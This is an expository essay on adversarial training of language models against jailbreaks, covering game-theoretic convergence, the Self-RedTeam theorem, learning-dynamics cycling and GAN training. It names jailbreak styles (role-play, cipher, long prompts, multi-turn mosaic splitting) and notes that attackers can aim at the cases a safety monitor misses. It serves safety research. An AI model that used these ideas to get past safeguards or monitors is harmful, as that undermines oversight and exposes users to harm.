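# What Adversarial Training Guarantees When It Cycles Without Converging

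## What would a converged attacker-defender game have guaranteed?

Adversarial training improves a machine-learning model by training it against attacks. One learner, the attacker, searches for inputs or moves that make another learner, the defender, fail. The defender then trains on what the attacker found, and the two usually repeat this for many rounds. Researchers have applied the method to image classifiers that must recognise deliberately altered pictures, to game-playing programs that practise against copies of themselves (self-play), and to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Developers of language models now use it too. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that trains at the same time as a collection of defending models.

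Any claim about how safe the trained defender is needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do and know and what resources it may use. The usual safety argument, borrowed from game theory, is that if training reaches a point where neither the attacker nor the defender can do better by changing its strategy, the defender already does as well as it can against the worst attack in the threat model. In practice, training often fails to reach such a point.

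### A game with three attacks and three defences

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do something its developer has forbidden. Suppose a model faces three kinds. One wraps the request in role-play, one writes it in cipher, and one buries it in a very long prompt. The developer can tune the model in three ways, each of which stops one attack completely but lets the other two succeed some of the time. The numbers below are invented attack success rates, in per cent.

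| | Role-play | Cipher | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defence R** | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| **Defence C** | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| **Defence L** | 30 | 60 | 0 |

The attacker wants a high attack success rate and the defender wants a low one, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opposing strategy. The attacker's best response to defence R is the long prompt, which succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

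The defender can also randomise, for instance by sending each request to one of three differently tuned models. If the probabilities of the three defences are *r*, *c* and *l*, role-play succeeds 60*c* + 30*l* per cent of the time, cipher 30*r* + 60*l*, and the long prompt 60*r* + 30*c*. These rates add up to 90 because the probabilities add up to 1, so at least one rate is 30 or higher. If each probability is one third, all three rates are exactly 30. The defender can therefore hold the worst attack's success rate to 30 per cent but no lower, which is the minimax value of the game. An attacker who picks among the three attacks with equal probability also succeeds 30 per cent of the time, whatever the defence.

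A defence's exploitability is the gap between that value and what the defence obtains against a best-responding opponent. This is the standard definition for two-player zero-sum games, given in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026). Defence R on its own loses 60 points to the long prompt, so its exploitability is 30. A coin flip between R and C loses 45 to the same attack, so its exploitability is 15. Using each of the three defences a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.

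A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. The only one in this table has each side playing its three options with equal probability. Defence R against the long prompt is not an equilibrium, because the defender would do better by switching to L. In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy belongs to a Nash equilibrium exactly when its exploitability is zero, and the safety argument depends on this fact. Zero exploitability means that the defender's worst-case loss is as low as it can be, but that loss can still be high. In this game, the converged defender fails 30 per cent of the time.

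Suppose the two sides train in turn, each playing a best response to the other's latest move. The attacker answers defence R with the long prompt. The defender then moves to L, the attacker to cipher, the defender to C, the attacker to role-play, and the defender back to R. The attack success rate is 60 per cent after each attacker move and 0 after each defender move, so a developer who stops the run just after a defensive update will see a perfect score.

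The model at the end of training, called the last iterate, is then one of the three pure defences, and its exploitability is 30. The time average, which is the mixture of all the models from training, weights the three defences equally after each full lap and has an exploitability of zero. A developer who keeps only the last iterate therefore gets a poor defender, even though the mixture from the same run is optimal.

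A learner's regret is its total loss over the whole run minus the loss of the best single strategy in hindsight. Over one lap the defender loses 60 three times, or 180. Any single defence, kept throughout, would have lost 90 to the same three attacks, so the defender's regret is 90 per lap. The attacker's regret is −90, because it gained 180 by changing its attack each time and would have gained 90 with any fixed attack. The two regrets add up to zero, and their sum is what matters for averages. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) records the well-known result that time averages approach an equilibrium when total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret is closely related to exploitability. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) uses the term "immediate regret" for what a player could gain by deviating in a single round.

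More careful learners than these can also fail to converge. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) cites a game of the same size, three rows by three columns, on which two versions of regret matching, a standard method for solving games, never converge in the last iterate. It also proves that a modified version converges to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum game that can be written as a payoff table, so non-convergence depends partly on the learning rule. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) proves that in a simplified model of image classification, any Nash equilibrium yields a robust classifier, but alternating best responses may never reach one.

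### Three ways of not converging

"The training did not converge" can describe three quite different situations.

**Orbiting parameters.** The model's parameters circle an equilibrium without reaching it. In the table, the defender's probabilities might move from 40/30/30 to 30/40/30 and on to 30/30/40. The worst attack against any of these mixtures succeeds 33 per cent of the time, so exploitability never exceeds 3 points. The damage depends on how wide the orbit is. Some movement does no damage, since a neural network's weights can change without changing its behaviour. Movement can also be harmless in games with many equilibria. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes players whose duality gap (the sum of the two sides' exploitabilities) shrinks to zero from players who settle on one particular equilibrium. Players can close the gap without settling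 on one equilibrium.

With **recurring strategies**, behaviour itself cycles, as in the sequence from R to L to C and back. Each checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, is vulnerable to an attack that an earlier checkpoint stopped. Testing new checkpoints against old attacks exposes this kind of cycling directly.

**Endless drift.** The table grows as new attacks and defences are added. Suppose someone discovers that a request hidden in a picture succeeds 90 per cent of the time against all three defences. The minimax value rises from 30 to 90. Using each defence a third of the time still has zero exploitability, because no available defence does better, but its worst-case failure rate has tripled. When the developer adds a fourth defence, the value changes again. The defender may still stop every old attack, in which case a test against old attacks will find no failures.

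Keeping a mixture of past models can help with an orbit or a recurrence, because the mixture includes defenses against the recurring attacks. It helps much less with drift, because past models may have no defense against a new attack.

### The Self-RedTeam theorem

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) states the equilibrium argument as a theorem for language models. Its method, Self-RedTeam, trains a single model to play both sides. As attacker, the model rewrites a seed request into a prompt, and as defender, it answers that prompt. A separate network, called a reward model, scores the exchange between −1 and 1. In the idealised game behind the theorem, an unsafe answer scores −1, a safe answer scores 0 or more, and a refusal scores 0. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries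 to lower it.

The theorem is that at a Nash equilibrium of this game the defender's answer to every possible prompt scores at least 0, and is therefore safe. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the defender is at equilibrium and some prompt draws an unsafe answer from it.
2. An attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the score at −1.
3. At equilibrium the attacker cannot gain by switching, so its actual strategy must already hold the score at −1, the lowest possible.
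4. The defender could then switch to refusing everything and score 0. It would gain by changing alone, so the pair was never an equilibrium.

In general, an equilibrium guarantees only the best loss available. The theorem can guarantee safety mainly because the defender can refuse. In the table above, refusal would be a fourth defence with a zero in every column, and it would lower the minimax value from 30 to 0.

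In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025), one of the method's developers, presents the argument and hopes that each patch, by changing the attacker's incentives, will push it towards new attacks until they "eventually cover the entire space of attacks". The theorem does not establish that. Liu and colleagues themselves describe it as a statement about equilibria, not a guarantee of reaching one, and they stopped their own runs at 200 training steps.

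The proof depends on several assumptions. Step 2 requires that the attacker can produce any prompt. "Safe" means a score of 0 or more from the reward model, which in most of the experiments is a classifier called WildGuard. If the classifier labels a harmful answer harmless, the defender can give that answer at equilibrium, and the attacker gains nothing by asking for it.

Step 4 needs a refusal that is always available and never penalised, but the system Liu and colleagues train penalises refusals of harmless requests. They therefore restrict defenders to a class that must not refuse harmless requests, and they hold that the theorem applies unchanged to this restricted game. The proof as written does not quite carry over, because it relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the restriction rules out. A repaired proof would use a defender that refuses harmful requests and answers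 harmless ones safely, which requires assuming that a model exists that can tell the two apart.

A language model samples its output, so the same prompt can draw a safe answer once and an unsafe one the next time. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that the theorem therefore bounds only the average score for each prompt, not the score of each answer. Take a borderline prompt to which a safe and helpful answer scores 0.5. A defender that gives this answer 80 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 20 per cent of the time averages 0.2, which satisfies the bound. This can happen at equilibrium on prompts the attacker never sends, because the defender loses nothing there and an attacker already holding the score at 0 has no reason to switch to them.

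Wen and colleagues therefore use a stricter notion, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give a best response to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. A best response puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. Since a refusal scores 0, those answers score at least 0, and every sampled answer is safe. Wen and colleagues add that computing such an equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models, and they approximate it by alternating training between the attacker and the defender.

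### Refusal as an equilibrium, and the cost of shared weights

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) takes the theorem as given and examines which defenders satisfy it. At one extreme is a defender that refuses everything, paired with an attacker that sends only prompts for which no safe answer scores above 0. This pair is a Nash equilibrium because the defender cannot improve on refusing and the attacker cannot push a refusing defender below 0. At the other extreme is an oracle that gives the best safe answer to every prompt. An attacker facing the oracle sends malicious prompts, for which the best possible score is 0, and that pair is an equilibrium too. The defender scores 0 in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from convergence alone which of the two the training has found.

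The result extends to conversations of any length. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that refusing throughout is optimal for the defender when the game counts only malicious interactions. It proposes instead maximising helpfulness among the defenders that never fail.

This criticism applies more to the theorem than to Self-RedTeam as built. Liu and colleagues saw the danger of blanket refusal, so half of their seed requests are harmless, the attacker is rewarded for keeping them harmless, and the defender is penalised for refusing them. These additions separate a useful defender from a useless one, but the theorem's idealised payoff leaves them out.

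*The Attacker in the Mirror* also objects to using a single set of weights for both roles. When the defender resists an attack, the training update makes the safe answer more likely and, because the weights are shared, makes the model less likely to write that attack again. When an attack succeeds, the update makes the attack more likely and the defender's failed answer less likely. The two roles cannot change independently, because a small step of size η that improves the defender changes the attacker's objective by roughly η times the inner product of the two roles' gradients (the directions in weight space that would improve each role). La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the model can drift towards self-consistency, where it stops producing attacks that are hard for it to resist. They instead freeze the base model and train a separate small add-on (an adapter) for each role.

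Independence also matters for the theorem, because a Nash equilibrium is defined by what each side could gain by changing while the other stays fixed. If the attacker and defender share weights, training can converge to a point where neither can improve without changing the other, and that point may not be an equilibrium of the original game.

The strength of the effect has to be measured, because the derivation is a first-order approximation and omits the role instructions that Self-RedTeam gives the model. Those instructions allow the same weights to behave quite differently as attacker and as defender. Two findings suggest that the interference is real. Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalise the training signal separately for each role, and La Malfa and colleagues report that separately trained attackers broke the base model about twice as often or more at the two sizes they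 compared.

### What an equilibrium leaves open

Even a converged game's guarantee covers only the attacks in its threat model. The theorem's game consists of one prompt and one answer. In a mosaic attack, the subject of *Reflections and Fragments*, the attacker splits a harmful request into pieces that look innocent one by one and collects the answers over several turns. Suppose answering a fragment helps an honest user in one conversation but completes a harmful answer in another, and the defender sees only the current prompt. It must then answer the fragment with the same probability *p* in both conversations. The attacker succeeds with probability at least *p*, so zero failure requires *p* = 0, and then the honest user gets no answer either. La Malfa and colleagues prove that a longer memory does not solve the problem in general if the defender still sees only a fixed number of recent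 prompts. More training in the single-turn game cannot close this gap, because that game does not include the attack.

Training may also stop at a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either side, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires that no change of any size helps. Suppose the attacker in the table knows only role-play and improves by rewording its existing prompts. Defence R stops every rewording, so neither side finds a nearby improvement. The success rate stays at 0 and training looks finished, although a long prompt would still succeed 60 per cent of the time. Common training practice makes this outcome more likely, because Liu and colleagues, like many others who fine-tune language models, penalise the model for moving far from its starting checkpoint, which also limits how far the attacker can search.

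Finally, real training yields approximate equilibria at best. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) uses the standard definition of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. Suppose that the Self-RedTeam game has a value of 0 and a defender's exploitability is 0.01. If the defender always either refuses or gives an unsafe answer, it can still answer its worst prompt unsafely 1 per cent of the time. If an attacker can send that prompt a hundred times and the answers are independent, the probability of at least one unsafe answer is about 63 per cent.

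That is the favourable case, because exploitability already accounts for the worst prompt. During training, developers usually measure the average loss against the current attacker. A defender with an average loss of 0.01 can still fail every time on one prompt in a hundred, and anyone who finds such a prompt has an attack that always works. La Malfa and colleagues make the same point about monitors that track a conversation for signs of harm: an attacker can aim for the cases a monitor misses, even if it rarely misses in ordinary use. Their safety bound therefore multiplies the monitor's worst-case miss rate by the number of turns. If that rate is 0.1 per cent, the chance of failure in a fifty-turn conversation is guaranteed to be at most 5 per cent.

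## Why do simple adversarial learners go round in circles?

In the table of three jailbreaks and three defences, each side switched directly to its best response. Most machine-learning systems change more gradually. A defender typically uses gradient descent, which changes the defender's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and an attacker uses gradient ascent, which raises the loss in the same way. A game in which each player controls one number is enough to show why these small steps don't stop the cycling.

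### The game xy

The defender chooses a number *x*, the attacker chooses a number *y*, and the defender's loss is *f*(*x*, *y*) = *xy*. The number *x* can represent how far the defender leans from an even split between two defences, and *y* how far the attacker leans from an even split between two attacks. The only equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0. At *x* = 0 the loss is zero whatever the attacker does, but at any other *x* the attacker can cause a positive loss by choosing a *y* of the same sign. If *y* must lie between −1 and 1, the exploitability of *x* is |*x*|.

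The slope of the loss is *y* in the *x* direction and *x* in the *y* direction. If both players adjust continuously, *x* therefore changes at the rate −*y* and *y* at the rate *x*. The squared distance from the equilibrium, *x*² + *y*², changes at the rate

2*x*·(−*y*) + 2*y*·*x* = 0.

The distance from the origin stays the same, so play circles for ever. Each player always moves in the direction that helps it against the opponent's current position. Starting from *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, the attacker raises *y* because *x* is positive, and the defender then lowers *x* because *y* is positive. When *x* reaches 0 the defender is perfectly safe, but *y* is now 1, so the defender keeps lowering *x* into negative values. The attacker then starts lowering *y* because *x* is negative, and the cycle continues.

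A computer has to take steps of some finite size η. If both players move at once, the new values are *x* − η*y* and *y* + η*x*. When these are squared and added, the cross terms cancel:

(*x* − η*y*)² + (*y* + η*x*)² = (1 + η²)(*x*² + *y*²).

The squared distance grows by the factor 1 + η² at every step, because each step follows the tangent to the circle and so leads outside it. The path is a circle only in the limit of zero step size. *Interaction Matters* (Liang and Stokes, 2018) derives the same growth for bilinear games in general (games whose loss is linear in each player's choice).

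With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by a factor of 1.01 per step. Over 100 steps this compounds to about 2.70, so a run that starts at distance 1 ends at distance 1.64 after roughly one and a half laps. With η = 0.01, covering the same arc takes 1,000 steps and the distance ends at 1.05. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral, but the distance still grows at any fixed step size.

Taking turns helps a little. If the attacker responds to the defender's new *x* instead of the old one, *x*² + *y*² − η*xy* remains constant, so play stays close to a slightly squashed circle and neither converges nor escapes.

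The game has no force that pulls a player back towards zero regardless of what the opponent does. Suppose we add a penalty for each player's distance from zero, so that the loss becomes *xy* + (μ/2)*x*² − (μ/2)*y*². Simultaneous steps now multiply the squared distance from equilibrium by (1 − ημ)² + η², which is 0.9901 when η and μ are both 0.1, and play spirals inward. Liang and Stokes prove that simultaneous gradient steps of a suitable size converge exponentially fast near any equilibrium with this kind of curvature, so the outward spiral is a problem of games that are nearly bilinear around their equilibrium.

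### Poincaré recurrence

In 1890, while studying three bodies moving under gravity, Henri Poincaré proved a theorem that covers cycles much more complicated than a circle. Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) state it informally in *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*: if a system preserves volume and every path stays within bounds, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often.

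If we follow a small blob of starting points all at once, the blob may stretch and twist, but its volume stays the same. A bounded region has limited room, so the blob must eventually overlap ground it has already covered. The blob as a whole cannot converge to a point, because that would shrink its volume to zero.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, showed that a large family of learning rules called "follow the regularised leader" behaves this way. The player keeps a running total of what each option would have earned and plays the mixture that maximises this total minus a penalty. The penalty stops the player from putting everything on the option currently in the lead. Different penalties give different methods, including multiplicative weights and a form of gradient descent. All are no-regret methods. In continuous time,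 their average regret falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the time elapsed, whatever the opponent does.

Their theorem covers two such learners in a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, meaning one in which both players use all their options with positive probability. In continuous time, almost every starting point leads to a recurrent path, even if the two players use different penalties.

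The proof by Mertikopoulos and colleagues generalises the circular case by tracking the differences between the options' running payoff totals. Each total grows at a rate that depends on the opponent's strategy and not on the player's own, so the motion preserves volume. A conserved quantity, which plays the role of *x*² + *y*², keeps the differences bounded. Poincaré's recurrence theorem then implies that, from almost every starting point, the motion returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often.

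The table of three jailbreaks has an interior equilibrium, where each side plays every option with probability one third, so the theorem applies. If a game has no interior equilibrium, the options that no equilibrium uses die out, and play may keep cycling among the rest. If the only equilibrium has each side playing a single option, play converges to it.

Refusal shows how much this condition matters. Adding it to the table as a fourth defence makes it the defender's only optimal strategy, and a regularised learner converges to it. If the developer instead counts each refusal as a loss of 40, refusing is worse than the loss of 30 that the even mixture guarantees. The learner then stops refusing over time and keeps cycling through the other three defences. In this game, the switch happens when the loss assigned to refusal passes 30.

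Low regret is no evidence against cycling. The learners in the theorem have excellent regret bounds, and the averages of their strategies approach equilibrium, but the strategies themselves never settle.

The theorem also assumes that the game stays the same. Fiez and colleagues let the payoffs change on a repeating schedule while the equilibrium stayed fixed, and proved that play is still recurrent, though the average strategies may no longer approach the equilibrium. They also show that recurrence can fail unless both conditions hold. A loop in which people keep inventing new attacks meets neither condition, so the theory doesn't imply that such a loop will return to its old strategies.

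### What changes when the players are networks

Training changes a neural network's strategy indirectly, by changing the weights that determine its behaviour. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) studies this with "hidden" bilinear games. Each player's parameters pass through a smooth function, and the outputs of the two functions are the strategies in an ordinary bilinear game. The loss can be a complicated, non-convex function of the parameters even though the underlying game is simple.

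Many of the earlier results carry over. When each player has two strategies and both can reach their equilibrium behaviour from the starting point, Flokas and colleagues find a conserved quantity and prove that the parameters follow a closed loop. With more strategies, they prove recurrence for cases such as sigmoid functions (S-shaped curves that turn any number into a value between 0 and 1), provided each strategy's weight has its own parameters. In discrete time, the quantity conserved in continuous time never decreases, so a run that does not start at the equilibrium cannot converge to it.

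With a hidden layer, training can also stop in the wrong place, which does not happen with *xy*. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender uses its first defence half the time, but that from its starting weights this probability can climb only to a local peak of 40 per cent. At the peak the gradient vanishes, so the defender stops moving. If the attacker is also stuck, at a strategy that keeps pushing the defender towards the peak, the whole system comes to rest. Flokas and colleagues construct games in which this happens from a set of starting points with positive volume, so a random start can lead to it. Training then looks finished when it is not, as it does at a local equilibrium. A flat training curve is worse evidence here than a cycling one, because the averages over the closed loops converge to the equilibrium.

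### Looking one step ahead

The players spiral outward because each reacts to where the other was. Extragradient, a method that *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) traces to Korpelevich in 1976, corrects for this with a trial step. Both players compute where a normal step would take them, measure the gradient there, and then use that gradient to move from their original positions.

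On *xy*, the trial point is (*x* − η*y*, *y* + η*x*). Using the gradients from that point, the real step gives

*x*_new = (1 − η²)*x* − η*y*,  *y*_new = (1 − η²)*y* + η*x*.

The squared distance now changes by the factor (1 − η²)² + η², or 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for every step size between 0 and 1. *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (2019) proves the corresponding result for bilinear games whose payoff matrix has full rank. The new update is identical to simultaneous gradient steps with the earlier penalty for straying applied to each player and μ = η, so looking ahead adds the missing pull without changing the game.

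Optimistic gradient descent has nearly the same effect but uses one gradient per step instead of two. Each player moves by twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which amounts to assuming that the gradient will keep changing as it just did. The table compares the methods on *xy*, starting at distance 1 with η = 0.1.

| Update | Change in squared distance per step | Distance after 100 steps |
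|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | × 1.01 | 1.64 |
| Alternating | small wobble, no trend | between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Extragradient | × 0.9901 | 0.61 |
| Optimistic | × 0.9899 in the long run | 0.61 |

Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, proved that the last iterate of the optimistic method converges in bilinear games, and that plain gradient descent diverges on the simplest of them. They also simulated a small GAN whose generator only had to learn the mean of a normal distribution. The GAN's expected loss is the *xy* game with the equilibrium moved to the true mean, much like the Dirac-GAN, another toy model with a single number per network. Plain gradient descent cycled, kept within bounds by a cap on the discriminator's weights. Momentum, a gradient penalty and extra discriminator steps narrowed the cycle but did not remove it, while the optimistic version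 converged.

Later work made the guarantee much stronger. Daskalakis and colleagues' first bound on the number of steps needed to get within a distance ε of the equilibrium grew roughly as 1/ε⁴, but Liang and Stokes proved that the number need only grow as log(1/ε). *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (de Montbrun and Renault, 2022) extended this exponential convergence to every payoff matrix, as long as the players' choices are unconstrained, and worked out which step sizes achieve it. In the example above, extragradient needs about 930 steps to get within 0.01 of the equilibrium and another 930 to get within 0.0001.

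### Where the correction stops working

These results assume exact gradients. Real training estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, which adds noise. On *xy*, extragradient's inward pull removes a fraction of about η² of the squared distance to the equilibrium at each step. If the noise in the two players' gradients has total variance *s*², it adds about η²*s*² back. These effects balance when the distance is about *s*, whatever the step size, so smaller steps do not bring the run any closer. With a direct penalty on straying, the fraction removed is about 2ημ instead, so smaller steps do help.

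*Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2026) confirms that noise can stop the last iterates of both extragradient and the optimistic method from converging, even on simple bilinear problems. It also proves that versions of the two methods that work on a slightly perturbed problem do converge, but slowly. If the length of the run is known in advance, the error bound shrinks as *T*^(−1/4), where *T* is the number of steps, so halving it takes sixteen times as many steps. If the length is not known, the bound shrinks as *T*^(−1/5), and halving it takes thirty-two times as many.

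Noise is manageable, at least in convex-concave games, where the loss is bowl-shaped in the defender's choice and dome-shaped in the attacker's. Non-convexity is harder to manage. In *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) built two-dimensional, almost bilinear games in which extragradient also ends up in a cycle. They assume, as standard theory does, that step sizes shrink towards zero, in which case simultaneous, alternating, extragradient and optimistic updates all end up following the same continuous-time motion.

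On *xy* that motion is a perfect circle, with no drift inward or outward, so extragradient's tiny correction determines the outcome. A slight change to the game can make the motion itself spiral towards one particular cycle, and the correction is then too weak to matter. Hsieh and colleagues also found games with a good, stable solution surrounded by an unstable cycle, where noise will probably drive the algorithm away from the solution. They suggest that bilinear games may be a poor test bed for GAN training methods, and their examples strongly support this.

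Cycling has no general fix, because finding even a local solution of an arbitrary min-max problem is computationally intractable. Researchers can still look for classes of non-convex games with enough structure for an algorithm to converge. *Escaping limit cycles* (Pethick, Latafat and colleagues, 2023) identifies one such class, in which many existing algorithms provably cycle. It gives a modified extragradient method, with adaptive step sizes, that converges on this class.

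Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, come closer to real networks. They prove that when each player is a sufficiently wide two-layer network with random starting weights, alternating gradient steps reach an approximate Nash equilibrium with high probability. The underlying game must be convex-concave, and each player's loss must include a strongly convex term in the network's output, which has a similar effect to the straying cost. The required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples. The guarantee does not cover the deep networks that developers use as attackers and defenders.

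### Can any learning rule always find an equilibrium?

All the failures so far belong to particular algorithms, so some other rule might still converge in every game. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves an impossibility theorem for games in general, including those that are not zero-sum. The theorem is easy to overstate because it depends on a special game and a demanding definition of convergence.

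The theorem covers rules that are continuous, deterministic and memoryless, so the players' current strategies determine where they go next. It doesn't cover random rules or rules that use the history of play, such as the optimistic method, which uses the previous gradient. The definition of convergence relies on chain recurrence. A point is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return to it with arbitrarily small nudges along the way. Every rule the theorem covers eventually carries play towards its chain recurrent points, so Milionis and colleagues count a rule as convergent only if those points are exactly the game's Nash equilibria. They prove that no such rule converges in this sense for one two-player game with three strategies on each side.

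That game is degenerate. Exact ties between payoffs give it infinitely many equilibria, which form a closed loop. Some starting points must end up off this loop, because if they all flowed onto it, the space of all strategies would need to have a hole like the loop's, and it has none. This argument is purely topological, so it holds however much computation the players can do.

Almost any small change to the payoffs breaks the ties, and Milionis and colleagues describe a convergent rule for every non-degenerate game. Accepting approximate equilibria does not entirely remove the obstacle. When payoffs run from 0 to 1, there is a set of games with positive volume for which, at some values of ε up to about 0.09, no rule has exactly the ε-approximate equilibria as its chain recurrent points. This is because the approximate equilibria of these games form a thickened ring, which still has a hole.

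Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that the real obstacle is computation. Under a weaker definition of convergence, which asks only that play from every starting point ends at some equilibrium, convergent rules exist for every game. The simplest picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it. This is useless as a theory of learning, since the players must already know the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues prove that computing this rule is about as hard as finding an equilibrium, because anyone who could compute its direction at a single point could search along that line for an equilibrium in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for computing the rule would therefore imply P = PPAD, where PPAD is a class of problems whose hardest members include finding a Nash equilibrium. Most computer scientists expect the two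 classes to differ.

They also construct a more elaborate rule for non-degenerate games, which divides the strategy space into regions that each contain an equilibrium. They show that computing this rule efficiently would have a similarly unlikely consequence. They use these results to motivate the Impossibility Conjecture, which says that if a convergent rule exists for every game and each of its steps can be computed in polynomial time, then P = PPAD.

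The known hardness of finding equilibria does not settle the conjecture, because each step of a rule could be quick to compute while the rule still needs exponentially many steps. Biggar and colleagues prove a partial version for rules that have an efficiently computable measure of progress that improves at every step until play reaches equilibrium. They also show that the usual proof method, which treats the rule as a black box and queries it at chosen points, is unlikely to establish the full conjecture.

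None of this rules out convergence in the games that matter most for adversarial training. Linear programming efficiently solves two-player zero-sum games with known payoffs. For the table of jailbreaks, the program minimizes a number *v*, subject to the constraint that no attack's success rate exceeds *v*. It returns the even mixture and the value of 30 without a training loop, so there is no cycling.

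Nobody can write down the corresponding program for a language model, because every possible prompt would need its own constraint. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word pieces the model reads), there are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Since developers cannot list the strategies, they train networks against each other instead, which loses the guarantees that the small game had.

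They may also leave the zero-sum class. Self-RedTeam, for instance, rewards the attacker for keeping harmless requests harmless, and that reward is not a loss to the defender. Once the two sides' scores no longer cancel, the linear program and the minimax value no longer describe the game, and the hardness results for general games become relevant again.

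## Does GAN training converge, and does it need to?

In a GAN, the generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator scores each image on how fake it looks. The discriminator trains on real and generated images to score the generated ones higher, while the generator trains to lower its own images' scores. This makes the generator the attacker and the discriminator the defender. Unusually for adversarial training, the developer normally keeps the attacker and discards the defender, so the quality of the generated images is what matters at the end.

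If both networks could represent any function, the game would have a single Nash equilibrium. At that equilibrium, the generator would reproduce the real data distribution exactly, and the discriminator would give every sample the same neutral score.

### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced a GAN to one parameter per network. In their Dirac-GAN, the real data always equal 0. The generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator gives any input *x* the score ψ*x*. The generator tries to lower, and the discriminator to raise, the loss

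*L*(θ, ψ) = *f*(ψθ) + *f*(0), where *f*(*t*) = −log(1 + e^(−*t*)).

The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0. Near zero, *f* is almost a straight line with slope *f*′(0) = 1/2, so the game there is the *xy* game at half speed. In continuous training, a small displacement from equilibrium evolves according to the matrix

| | θ | ψ |
|---|---|---|
| **Rate of change of θ** | 0 | −1/2 |
| **Rate of change of ψ** | 1/2 | 0 |

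The eigenvalues of this matrix are ±*i*/2. An eigenvalue's real part gives the rate at which a displacement grows or shrinks, and its imaginary part gives the rate at which it rotates. Here the real part is zero, so the displacement rotates without shrinking. Because the matrix is only an approximation, the zero real part doesn't rule out a slow inward drift. Mescheder and colleagues do so by showing that θ² + ψ² stays exactly constant, which means that from any starting point, training orbits the equilibrium at a fixed distance.

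As in the *xy* game, the discriminator's slope ψ is steepest just when the generator's parameter θ reaches 0, so it pushes the generator past 0. Even a generator that starts at exactly 0 will leave if ψ is not also 0. When θ = 0, the loss does not depend on ψ, so nothing flattens the discriminator.

The loss is a poor measure of progress in this game. It equals its equilibrium value whenever ψθ = 0, which happens four times per lap. The generator is perfect at two of those points, but at the other two it is as far from the data as it ever gets, and the discriminator gives every input the same score. A developer who stops training when the discriminator can no longer tell real from fake may therefore stop when the generator is at its worst.

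Mescheder and colleagues argue that real images create the same problem, because they probably occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. The discriminator can slope steeply away from that surface without increasing its loss, and the slope then pushes the generator off it. Earlier work had proved that GAN training converges near equilibrium when the data fill the space around them, and the Dirac-GAN shows that the proof needs a condition like this.

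### Gradient penalties

A gradient penalty charges the discriminator for having a steep slope. The version called R1 adds γ/2 times the average squared gradient of the score at real images, and R2 does the same at generated images. In the Dirac-GAN the gradient is ψ everywhere, so both penalties equal γψ²/2. The eigenvalues become

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − *f*′(0)²).

For any positive γ, both eigenvalues now have negative real parts. With γ = 0.2 they are about −0.1 ± 0.49*i*, and each lap ends about 28 per cent as far from equilibrium as it began. At γ = 1 the rotation disappears. A much stronger penalty slows convergence. At γ = 5, one eigenvalue is only about −0.05. The penalty acts on the discriminator alone, but both players converge because the rotation keeps turning the generator's error into discriminator slope, which the penalty reduces.

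Convergence depends on which slope the penalty targets. WGAN-GP, a popular variant, penalises the discriminator when its slope differs from 1 rather than from 0, so the discriminator keeps pushing the generator after it has reached the data. Mescheder and colleagues found that WGAN-GP does not converge on the Dirac-GAN.

They also prove that R1 and R2 make general GANs converge exponentially fast if training starts close enough to an equilibrium, though the theorem doesn't specify how close. The proof also requires that the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly and that the discriminator can detect any departure from it.

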